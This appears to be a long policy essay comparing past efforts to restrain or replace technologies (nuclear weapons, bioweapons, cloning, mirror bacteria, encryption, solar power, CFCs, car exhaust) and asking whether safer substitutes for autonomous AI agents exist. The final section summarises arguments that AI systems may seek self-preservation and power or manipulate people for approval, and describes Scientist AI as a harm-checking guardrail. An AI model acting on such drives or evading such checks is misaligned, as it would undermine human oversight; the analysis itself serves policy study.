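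Individual histories are also more complicated than the idea of a substitute suggests. Narang counts Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as successes that did not pursue nuclear weapons. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) finds that all three went some way towards acquiring them despite having security guarantees. South Korea started a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops, and dropped it under American pressure. This suggests that a guarantee, unlike a cheaper or better product, works partly because the protector can threaten to take it away.

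A guarantee can fail even when the ally believes in it. In *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, Sukin gave 1,233 people in Britain a scenario in which Russia attacks a NATO member, and varied how credible the American guarantee was. She found little sign that people saw a credible guarantee as a substitute for British weapons. A credible guarantee made them fear that the United States would drag them into a war, and it increased support for spending on Britain's own nuclear forces. However, Britain already has an arsenal, and voters who want to improve one may not want to build one from nothing.

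Allies also have to keep believing in a security guarantee for decades. *Friendly Proliferation*, a June 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a crisis of confidence in traditional security arrangements. People in Seoul and Tokyo still debate building national nuclear arsenals, and Poland, Germany and the Nordic countries have had vocal debates of their own. Guarantees have probably reduced the number of nuclear states, but anyone who offers a promise in place of a technology has to keep honoring it.

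### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

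The Soviet biological weapons program is the worst known violation of an arms treaty, and it shows how hard violations are for outsiders to detect. A laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, and even the deaths at Sverdlovsk did not settle whether the Soviet Union was making weapons. Yet most countries appear to have kept to the treaty. As far as historians can tell, no state has used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague in the Second World War.

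Grace includes biological weapons in her list but adds that they may not be useful. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States also had a substitute, since its nuclear weapons could deter any enemy that germs could. It had good reason to prefer that poorer countries not have a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Those countries gave up more under the convention because they had no nuclear arsenal to fall back on. The Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal and broke the convention anyway, so at least one great power thought biological weapons were worth having.

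### Human cloning and mirror-image bacteria

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many countries then banned human reproductive cloning, and the United Nations passed a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005. The technique kept improving, and a laboratory in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. In almost thirty years, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. A sect claimed to have done so in 2002 but never produced any evidence.

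Grace finds it striking that countries have held back from human cloning without much explicit coordination, although she thinks it would make them more competitive. Barnett and colleagues say the advantage would come too slowly for cloning to be a fair test of whether countries can hold back a technology, and on this point they are probably right. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit, and the clones might choose other careers. Cloning is the only way to copy a living person, but few people want a copy. Most people who can't have children just want a child, and fertility treatment or adoption can give them one.

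A single cloned baby would be hard to detect if the parents and doctors kept quiet. Doctors have refrained from cloning humans mainly because they would risk prison and disgrace for a procedure that often harms cloned animals. The Chinese scientist who used CRISPR to edit babies' genes went to prison after he made his work public.

Scientists tried to stop mirror-image bacteria before anyone could make them. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, so the enzymes, viruses and immune cells that attack ordinary bacteria might not recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They thought making one was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support attempts. Kate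 Adamala, a University of Minnesota biologist who signed the warning, gave up her own project to make a mirror cell.

The warning did not ask chemists to stop making single mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed how much of the research that could lead to a mirror cell should be allowed. The mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that builds proteins, is a difficult case because it would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

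As far as anyone knows, nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but after less than two years this is weak evidence that restraint works, because nobody could have made one in that time anyway. Restraint will be properly tested only when the remaining steps become easy, and by then a single laboratory might be enough to break it.

### Strong encryption

Encryption had many more customers. Barnett and colleagues recall that the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. It classified encryption as a munition, which put it under weapons export rules, and promoted the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls but let the government recover the key. They say these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread across the internet.

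That account is broadly right, though it overstates how far the government got against developers. The government investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose program PGP had spread abroad, for about three years and never charged him. The Clipper chip failed within about three years. The export rules lasted until 2000, though they were repeatedly loosened. Until then, American companies often sold foreigners a weak version of their encryption with a 40-bit key, which has only about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke one of these keys in under four hours.

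Only encryption could keep a message private on an open network, and anyone who installed the software benefited at once. One person could also send a copy abroad in seconds without anyone noticing. The American export controls divided countries, because the government wanted to keep strong encryption from foreigners while Americans used it freely at home. Companies elsewhere were happy to sell it, and American firms complained that they were losing business. The case shows how hard it is for one country to restrict a technology that others do not fear.

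In 2015, after the export policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption keys it had required for exported software, and that attackers could trick a browser into using them.

### The five cases compared

| Case | What else could do the job | Size and speed of the advantage | How visible a breach is | How long restraint has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No other weapon, but an ally's guarantee does part of the job | Very large and immediate | A test is obvious, preparation much less so | Only in part: five more owners since 1963, and South Africa for a time |
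| Biological weapons | For strong states, nuclear weapons | Uncertain, slow and hard to control | Barely visible | In force since 1975, with a Soviet violation until about 1992 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Nothing copies a person, but other methods give people children | Small, and decades away | Hidden unless someone talks | No confirmed case since 1997 |
| Strong encryption | Nothing on an open network | Large and immediate for users | Almost invisible, since copying takes seconds | Clipper about three years, export rules until 2000 |
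| Mirror-image bacteria | Chemists can make mirror molecules without a living cell | Modest, and perhaps a decade away | Low, but few laboratories have the skill | Since December 2024, untested so far |

Cloning and mirror bacteria, the two cases with no known breach, offer the smallest and slowest advantages, while encryption, where restraint failed completely, offered a large and immediate one. Barnett and colleagues would expect this. Nuclear weapons fit their view less well, because the advantage was enormous and yet most countries that could have built them did not. Visibility explains less than one might expect, since cloning would be easy to hide and nobody seems to have done it. Restraint can therefore last without inspectors if hardly anyone wants to cheat.

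### Whether the successes were easy

Many of the technologies that were never built are ones that nobody wanted. A ban on something useless gets credit for a result that would have happened anyway. One way to avoid this mistake is to look for people who made large sacrifices to get the technology. By that test, demand for cloning was small. The Soviet programme shows real demand for biological weapons in at least one country, and millions of people wanted encryption.

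States wanted nuclear weapons very much. By Maas's count, between 31 and 38 states undertook or considered a programme. Ten, including South Africa, have built their own bombs, so about 70 per cent stopped short. Some of those had only looked into the idea, and others would have dropped it because of the cost. But even if half of those that stopped would have stopped anyway, restraint kept the number of builders at 10 instead of 20 or more.

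The opposite mistake is to count every incomplete success as a failure. Whether restraint on nuclear weapons failed depends on its goal. It failed in 1945 if the goal was to prevent them entirely, but someone who wanted fewer nuclear wars, fewer owners or fewer chances for an accident can reasonably call the same history a partial success.

Even temporary secrecy can be valuable. Grace mentions that in the early 1940s the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged for journals to hold back nuclear research that might help Germany. They could not keep the physics secret for good, but they only needed to keep it from Germany during the war.

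The nuclear case is therefore the most informative of the five, because demand was strong and restraint still had an effect. It supports the limited claim that countries can greatly reduce the spread of a technology that has no substitute, at least if they offer something in return and the technology needs rare materials and large factories. It includes no example of the leading powers giving up such a technology while a rival had it.

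### What carries over to a general-purpose technology

Only encryption comes close to being a general-purpose technology. Banks, shops, hospitals and telephone companies all depend on it, though it performs one function in each of them. Restraint also failed most completely with encryption, partly because it was so useful that each new business that depended on it became another opponent of the government's efforts to restrict it.

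Maas reaches a similar conclusion about AI. States have found it easier to give up a technology on their own when it needed many years of work with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also helped when one institution controlled the whole project, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI. A company can sell an early version of a general-purpose technology and use the money to build the next one, which isn't possible with a half-finished atomic bomb.

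Security guarantees would also be harder to copy. Most states wanted a bomb for safety, which an ally could promise in one treaty. A country that gave up a general-purpose technology would miss out on cheaper goods, new medicines and military strength. Its partners would have to promise to share all of these, and to keep sharing them as the technology improved. Such a promise is possible, but Healey's 95 per cent would be hard to reach.

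Countries and scientists can hold back one part of a technology and let the rest go ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries build power reactors while most of them give up nuclear weapons, and mirror biologists want to keep making mirror molecules without making living mirror cells. Grace mentions an example closer to a general-purpose technology. In the 1970s, biologists who had just learned to combine the DNA of different species paused some of their own experiments and met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules. The rules that followed prohibited certain experiments, and genetic engineering later became a large industry.

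The pause at Asilomar was easy because few companies had invested in the field yet and nearly all the scientists involved could know one another. The authorities relaxed the rules within a few years, when the feared accidents didn't happen. Nobody found out whether biologists would have kept to the rules if the forbidden experiments had turned out to be profitable.

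## What clean energy and the ozone treaty show about creating substitutes

Solar power and the replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals are the usual examples of governments helping to create a substitute. Sceptics say these substitutes already existed or would have come anyway. Whether they are right depends on what engineers could make before governments acted and what would probably have happened otherwise.

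### How solar power found its buyers

Engineers at Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, long before governments had climate policies. Four years later the American satellite Vanguard 1 carried solar cells into orbit, where price hardly mattered because nobody could deliver fuel. In the 1970s companies began to sell panels for navigation buoys, offshore platforms and remote telephone relays. These buyers accepted prices that no household would pay because they would otherwise have had to ship in batteries or diesel.

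Small markets like these could bring about only part of the fall in the cost of solar panels. That cost has fallen by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production has doubled. At that rate, cutting it from $29 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012 takes about 15 doublings, or a nearly 28,000-fold increase in cumulative production. The first doublings require few panels because the total is still tiny, but the last ones need a mass market, and in the 1990s panels were still far too expensive for one.

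Governments created that market. Japan began subsidising panels on houses in 1994. A German law of 2000 set a feed-in tariff, which made grid operators buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years, at first about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a household that paid €7,000 for panels producing 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year would get its money back in 14 years, compared with 140 years at a market price of 5 cents.

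Chinese manufacturers met much of the demand for panels. According to *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, published by the University of California's IGCC, the industry developed before 2009 as an export business with help from local governments. City officials, whose careers depended partly on local growth, offered firms cheap land, tax breaks and cash. After the financial crisis, many European governments withdrew their subsidies for installing panels, and China's central government created a domestic market to save the industry. So nobody planned the whole sequence, in which German voters paid for panels to get clean power and Chinese mayors funded factories to get local growth.

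### What made the panels cheaper

Acemoglu and Johnson offer the falling cost of renewable power as proof that people can redirect technology, but a falling cost can have many causes. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to separate them. They started from an equation for what a panel costs to make:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

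The yield is the share of panels that come out without faults. Factory costs include labour, electricity and equipment. In the equation, these costs are about 46 per cent lower per panel at a plant ten times the size.

Several things improved at once, which makes it hard to divide the credit. If a manufacturer uses half as much silicon and the price of silicon also halves, the silicon bill falls by three-quarters, and neither change explains this alone. Kavlak and colleagues divided the credit with logarithms:

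saving from one change = C̃ × ln(new value / old value)

C̃ is an average of the affected costs over the period. For efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, C̃ is about $12.30 per watt between 1980 and 2001. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 per cent, which cut the cost by 12.30 × ln(13/8), or about $6 of the total fall of $25. The table shows how much each change contributed, as a percentage of the fall in cost.

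| Change | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24 | 12 | 23 |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22 | 14 | 21 |
| Cheaper silicon | 18 | 3 | 16 |
| Less silicon per panel | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Larger wafers (the slices of silicon in a panel) | 11 | 16 | 11 |
| Larger factories | 8 | 36 | 11 |
| Fewer faulty panels | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Other factory costs | −5 | 4 | −4 |

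Kavlak and colleagues then looked for the causes of each change, and attributed 59 per cent of the whole fall to public and private research, 22 per cent to economies of scale and 7 per cent to learning from routine production. These figures mostly describe the years before Germany's tariff, because $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. But a panel at $4 a watt was still a niche product, and the later fall to about $1 did more to make solar power competitive. During that later fall, larger factories saved more than any other single change.

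They estimate roughly that policies that enlarged the market caused about 60 per cent of the fall in cost. They count all the savings from scale and routine learning, and half of those from research, because private firms paid for about half the research. If private research achieved nothing, which they think unlikely, the figure would still be about a third. Public research, which is also government policy, adds roughly another 30 per cent on the same assumptions as the 60 per cent estimate.

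These figures probably overstate the effect of policy. They count all cost-cutting by private firms as a response to policy, although some firms were selling to buoy and telephone companies that needed no subsidy. They also leave out luck, such as chance meetings between the right people. Up to 23 per cent of the fall came from outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and they borrowed the chip makers' methods of growing and slicing crystals.

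### What would have happened without subsidies

To estimate what would have happened without subsidies for buyers, Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, modelled competition among 15 firms that together made about 70 per cent of conventional solar panels. In the model, firms decide how many panels to sell in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world, and whether to pay for research that raises efficiency and so lowers their costs. Gerarden fitted the model to data for 2010 to 2015, then removed the subsidies.

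With technology held fixed, Gerarden estimates that buyers would have installed 51 per cent less solar capacity. When he also let firms cut back their research, installations were 78 per cent lower. The first figure is firmer because it agrees with earlier studies of smaller markets. The second depends on how much efficiency reduces costs, and his estimates of efficiency's share of the fall in production costs over those years range from 3 to 32 per cent.

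The research response matters because without it governments might have done better to wait for panels to get cheaper on their own. German subsidies also benefited other countries, because the research they prompted improved panels that firms sold everywhere. In the model, 86 per cent of the extra installations from this research were outside Germany. A country that considers only its own benefit will therefore tend to spend too little on a substitute.

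China's solar subsidies seem to have been worth the money even counting only the benefits to China. Between 2007 and 2020, 43 of China's 358 city regions introduced some form of solar subsidy. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared these cities with a weighted mix of others that had developed similarly beforehand but never adopted a subsidy. Solar patents rose by 64 per cent in the cities with subsidies, or about 8 more a year for an average city. Support for factories and research had larger effects on the industry than support for installing panels.

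Banares-Sanchez and colleagues modelled the whole of China to account for cities luring firms away from their neighbours, which can benefit a city without helping solar power as a whole. In the model, local subsidies explain about half of the fall in solar prices and 45 per cent of the growth in solar innovation. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, before counting the value of lower carbon emissions. A country can therefore have a selfish reason to create a substitute, but it rarely has one to give up a technology.

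The three sets of estimates cover different years and measure different things, so their percentages can't be added together. Two of them also rely on models of what would have happened under different conditions. But all three point to a large effect from government support, which is fairly strong evidence against the view that the subsidies made little difference.

The subsidies may also have held back other solar technologies. *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation in the Global Solar* (2020), by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that cheap Chinese panels undermined promising alternatives to the standard design. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025), a preliminary study of firms' patents, also reports a negative effect from the new Chinese competition. If ITIF is right, governments overcame the early lead of fossil fuels by giving an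 early lead to one kind of silicon panel. That seems to have been worthwhile so far, but it would not have been if silicon had stopped improving at $4 a watt.

A government can also make the dirty technology more expensive and let companies choose the alternative. In a 2016 study of car industry patents, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that companies facing higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology such as electric and hybrid cars. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, puts the elasticity of this effect between 0.84 and 0.97, so a 10 per cent rise in the price of petrol goes with 8 to 10 per cent more clean patents. Aghion's group also found path dependence, meaning that companies tended to keep working on whichever kind of engine they had patented before.

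### How much energy solar and wind supply

Doubters cited solar's 2 per cent share of world energy, while others cited renewables' 40 per cent share of European Union electricity. These figures measure different things, and the second also comes from a rich region with strong climate policies. It includes hydroelectric dams, many of which were built before climate change became a concern.

Ember, a think tank that collects electricity statistics, gives these shares of electricity for 2024:

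| | World | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 7% | 11% |
| Wind | 8% | 17% |
| All renewables | 32% | 47% |

In 2025 solar and wind together passed fossil fuels in the European Union, with 30 per cent of electricity against 29.

Electricity makes up about a fifth of the world's final energy use, so solar's 7 per cent of electricity is about 1.4 per cent of that energy. Solar and wind together supply about 3 per cent. Published figures vary because statisticians disagree about how to compare electricity with fuel. A typical coal plant burns 100 units of energy to produce 40 units of electricity. Some statisticians therefore count 40 units of solar electricity as the 100 units of coal it can replace, which makes solar's share two and a half times as large as counting it as 40. Depending on the method, solar supplies between 1 and 3 per cent of the world's energy, so the doubters' 2 per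 cent was a fair figure.

They were less fair in concluding that solar energy was still only a promise. Its share of world electricity was about 1 per cent in 2015, and most of the growth since then came after panels became cheap. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) reports that electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90 per cent less than in 2010. It also found that 91 per cent of new renewable capacity produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil alternative. These figures exclude the cost of batteries and backup plants, which matter more as solar's share grows.

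Governments wanted a substitute for fossil fuels that could compete, and they got one for much of the electricity supply. If the goal is to burn less fossil fuel, clean energy has not yet succeeded. It has slowed the growth in fossil fuel use, but the world still burned a record amount in 2024 because total demand for energy grew.

### What could replace CFCs before the treaty

Manufacturers first used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in 1928. CFCs were cheap and didn't burn, poison people or corrode metal, so companies later also used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners, and to clean microchips. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Some newspapers and scholars have since said this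 was easy because replacements were readily available.

CFC spray cans already had good substitutes. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and people switched to pumps and roll-on deodorants at almost no cost. For refrigerators and air conditioners, possible substitutes were known, but most weren't ready to use. Chemists knew that a good replacement had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine, and they had known most of the candidates for decades. Factories already made one, HCFC-22, on a large scale, but its toxicity limited its use. Nobody had worked out how to produce the others cheaply in bulk, how toxic they were, or whether existing machines could run on them.

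Several producers began research on replacements for CFCs in the late 1970s. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze other uses of CFCs, but industry blocked the plan, and by about 1981 the research had stopped. The producers expected the replacements to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them without a rule restricting CFCs.

DuPont, which made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, made a similar point in 1986, saying it could have replacements ready in about five years, provided governments gave it a reason to make them. It kept resisting drastic cuts even after the treaty. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify them. Later that month, after a large scientific review blamed CFCs for the loss of ozone, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

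### What the Montreal Protocol changed

The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban trade in products made with CFCs. A country could not expect to take over the market by refusing to sign. DuPont and its competitors faced the same limits, so a company that spent money on a more expensive replacement no longer had to fear rivals who kept selling cheap CFCs.

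Dugoua tested whether the ozone treaty led to new research. She listed 14 candidate replacements and counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned each one. For comparison, she chose industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, such as benzene and formaldehyde, whose patent counts had followed a similar trend before 1987. A general boom in chemical research should have raised the counts for these chemicals too.

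After 1987, the number of patents per year on the average replacement chemical rose by about 21 more than the number on the comparison chemicals. This was an increase of almost 400 per cent over the earlier average of 5.4. Articles rose by more than 500 per cent. But 40 per cent of the patents mention several chemicals, and this method counts them more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 replacements as a single chemical and compared it with a weighted mix of others, which gave increases of 135 per cent for patents and 177 per cent for articles. These smaller figures are probably closer to the truth, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

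The monthly patent figures are also evidence against the idea that companies had finished the inventions earlier and kept them secret until the treaty made them valuable. Such companies should have rushed to file in the months after the signing, before a competitor did, but filings rose gradually. Of the firms that patented replacements after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 per cent of the patents. DuPont and another large producer, Allied, filed some important patents within weeks of the signing, so they may have had a head start on some technologies.

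Separating the treaty's effect from that of the science is harder. The review that blamed CFCs came only six months after the signing, and public alarm about the "ozone hole", rather than the treaty, could have driven the research. Dugoua answers that consumer pressure is an unlikely cause, because patents also rose for replacements that only industrial customers used. But chemical companies may have expected stricter rules because of the same scientific news, whatever the treaty said. Her estimates also include the effect of later agreements and national laws, so they measure the whole effort to protect the ozone layer, not only the 1987 treaty.

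Those later agreements went much further. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Economic theory had suggested that countries sign such treaties only when the cuts are so cheap that they would make most of them anyway. Dugoua thinks this overlooks what companies learn from the first cuts. Suppose governments will accept a cost of up to $10 per kilogram of CFCs avoided. The first half of the cuts costs $5 per kilogram and the second half $20, so they agree only to the first half. If the research for the first half brings the cost of the second down to $8, they will agree to that too. A modest treaty can therefore lead to an ambitious one if the early steps teach companies something they need for the later ones.

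Within a decade of the treaty, the production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent, but the replacements were more harmful than people had hoped. HCFCs still damage ozone a little, and governments are phasing them out as well. HFCs do not damage ozone, but they warm the climate. A kilogram of HFC-134a, which replaced the CFC in car air conditioners, traps over a thousand times as much heat over a century as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. In 2016, almost thirty years after the Montreal treaty, governments agreed to cut HFCs.

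### A standard that nobody could yet meet

The ozone treaty required cuts that industry thought it could manage with some research. American car standards were more ambitious. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same proportion a year later. This is the classic example of a technology-forcing rule, a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet at acceptable cost.

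Carmakers protested that they could not comply in time, and they were partly right. After a court case the EPA granted a delay in 1973, and Congress later granted more. But by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases. Inventors had been working on them since the 1950s. Lead ruins a converter, so the rule also brought unleaded petrol to filling stations. Carmakers met the original limit for unburned fuel in 1980 and the one for carbon monoxide in 1981. By then Congress had relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides, and new cars didn't meet the original one until the 1990s.

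So the rule worked even though the deadline failed. The law gave carmakers a reason to fit a device that cost them money and mainly improved the air for other people. A regulator that depends entirely on the industry for information can't check claims that nobody can comply. In this case the government had grounds to doubt them, because Honda showed in the early 1970s that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a converter.

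### What the successes have in common

| | Solar power | CFC replacements | Cleaner cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers still got | Electricity | Cooling, foam, clean electronics | A car that drives |
| Measure of harm | Carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour | Ozone lost per kilogram | Grams of pollutant per mile |
| Whom policy worked through | Buyers with a guaranteed price | A few large chemical firms | A few large carmakers |
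| What existed beforehand | A working but very expensive panel | Known chemicals, mostly untested in use | Early catalytic converters |
| Time taken | About 60 years from the first practical cell to low cost | 9 years from the treaty to the end of most production in rich countries | About 11 years for two of the three limits |

In each case customers wanted a well-defined product that the replacement could also deliver. This condition was hardest to meet for CFCs, because companies used them for so many things. The EPA website lists 1,001 requests by firms to use a particular replacement for a particular purpose, and the agency had to judge each one. A general-purpose technology has far more uses than CFCs had, and new ones keep appearing, so almost by definition it would not meet this condition.

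Officials could also measure the harm. They could put a car on a test stand and read the result without knowing how a converter worked, and companies knew exactly what they had to achieve. The HFCs show that this can still go wrong if people measure only one kind of harm. Some dangers of a general-purpose technology can be measured, such as the smoke from a steam engine, but many depend on what people use it for, which no factory test can show.

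The feature of the CFC industry that a general-purpose technology is most likely to share is its small number of producers. A handful of companies may make the technology's essential parts even if millions of people use them. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements too. A producer whose whole business is the dangerous technology has much more to lose. Solar power did not depend on having few producers, since anyone could make panels, and governments influenced the makers by paying their customers.

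Time may be the hardest feature of these cases to reproduce. How long a replacement took depended mainly on how close it was to working when policy began. Chemical companies needed about a decade because they already knew the chemicals, while solar panels needed several decades of buyers and research. Both replacements could arrive late and still do a great deal of good only because the damage they address builds up gradually, which may not be true of the harm from a general-purpose technology.

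In all three cases, people also kept the larger technology and changed only part of it. Refrigerators got a new fluid and cars got a new exhaust system. Electricity is itself a general-purpose technology, and engineers changed how they produced it while everything people plugged in kept working. Governments could do the same for another general-purpose technology only if its danger came from a part that engineers can replace.

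## Whether advanced AI has a safer substitute

The part of AI that worries people most is the general autonomous agent, a system that takes a goal in almost any field, works out the steps and carries them out itself. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) wants society to build other kinds of AI instead. Barnett and colleagues call the choice between agents and tools a false one, because agents will be so useful that somebody will build them anyway. The four views differ most sharply on whether something safer can do the work of agents. If it can, AI resembles electricity from coal, and a government can pay for the alternative, but if nothing can, AI is closer to the nuclear bomb.

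### What a substitute would have to do

A substitute for agents has to do most of what agents do. It may cost more, but the difference must be small enough for buyers to accept or for a government to offset with a subsidy or a law. It also must not develop the dangers of agents as it improves. Clean energy met this condition easily, since making a solar panel more efficient doesn't make it emit carbon dioxide. An AI tool, however, might well become an agent as companies make it more useful.

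People worry about at least two dangers from agents. One is loss of control. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gain power, because both help it reach the goal. The other danger is that agents will leave most people with no work that anyone will pay for. Some candidate substitutes address only one of these dangers.

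A partial switch may also achieve less in AI than in energy. Even if tools replaced agents in 80 per cent of uses, one of the remaining agents might be enough to cause a disaster.

### Specialised systems

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids. Engineers trained it on shapes that laboratories had measured. In 2020 it won the main international contest for such predictions by a wide margin, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins. AlphaFold does not make plans and cannot order chemicals or send emails, and more accurate predictions would not change that.

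Drago would like to see the same approach in many other fields, with narrow superhuman tools that outcompete more general systems. But AlphaFold's problem was unusually suitable because scientists can measure a protein's shape, and engineers could use those measurements to correct the program's errors. Nobody has a comparable record of correct answers for running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

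General models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a specialised system probably has less of an advantage on tasks that are mostly reading and reasoning. Its advantage should be larger when the data look nothing like ordinary text, as with proteins.

### Bounded services and tools

One way to cover the whole range is to combine many limited systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each have a bounded task. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third check the designs for faults. When people need something new, services that specialise in AI development build it. Together the services could do anything a general agent could, though none of them would pursue a goal of its own across the whole range. Engineers already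 build complicated products this way. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate parts for seeing, planning and understanding speech.

Drexler also thinks people could keep the important decisions without falling behind their rivals. He accepts that a missile defence or a trading program has to act faster than a person can. But a general or a chief executive usually has time to think. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so human leaders could choose among them and lose very little.

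In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre rules out AI systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. His alternative is "Tool AI", which covers all other systems. An auction-bidding program is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. DeepMind's AlphaGo is very capable but can only play Go. Systems with two of the properties are riskier, and developers would need to manage them carefully. Engineers could also combine several components into a capable, general system, as long as people could follow and control what it does.

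Where such a system acts alone, Keep the Future Human asks for a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the program off. Programmers can now prove simple properties of short programs, and the hope is that AI will help them do the same for much larger ones. Keep the Future Human also claims that society would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of general agents, though it admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and counts this as a real loss.

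Parts of both proposals exist in late 2026. Companies connect AI models to search engines, calculators and other programs that check the results. But the models are far more general than the services Drexler described, and the companies also sell them as agents.

Drexler sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. Anyone with access to comprehensive services could use them to build an agent, and he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. Services that work together might also start to behave like an agent unintentionally. He is probably right that agents add little to most useful work if services are good enough, but some people will still want a system that makes money for them on its own. His design could therefore do most of what agents can do, but it would avoid their dangers only if people enforced a limit on agents.

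### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, wants to build a system that has no goals. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where he leads research, calls its design "Scientist AI". Companies today usually train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues think both steps can produce goals that nobody intended. The model may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from imitating people, and may learn to manipulate people to win their approval.

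Scientist AI would start by labelling its sources. If a newspaper wrote that a bank was safe, the training data would record that this newspaper made the claim on a certain date. Whether the bank was safe would remain an open question. The system could then learn to explain why people say things without assuming that what they say is true.

LawZero would next train a predictor on these records. For any statement y and context x, it would estimate

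Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here Q is the predictor's answer, and P is the probability an ideal reasoner would assign to the statement given all the data D. The training would reward the predictor for explaining the data, and never for what happens when someone uses its answer. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence invariance". A predictor trained this way could forecast that a lie would calm investors, but its training would not give it an incentive to tell the lie.

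The predictor wouldn't act. Separate code that people can inspect would run searches or use other tools, and would ask the predictor about the likely harm before releasing an answer. It would withhold the answer if

ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld) > α

where α is a limit that the designers choose. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of harm at 0.5 per cent if the system gives the answer and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. The left side is then about 1.6, so a limit of 1 would block the answer.

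The main result is a proof that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get past the check repeatedly, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in many separate answers that fit together. If a disaster needed ten such errors and each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the probability of all ten would be one in ten billion. But if one blind spot caused all ten errors, the probability could be as high as 10 per cent. The proof therefore depends on training not pushing the errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would not, because training does not reward a predictor for the harm its answers would do. The proof does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power.

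LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the proof as evidence that accuracy and safety do not conflict. That may be true of predictions, but a firm that wants its accounts done needs more than predictions. LawZero is studying how to build agents on top of the predictor, but the proof does not cover them. In the meantime, it proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' systems. Used this way, Scientist AI is what Sandbrink's group would call a safety technology, like carbon capture on a coal plant, rather than a replacement for the systems it guards.

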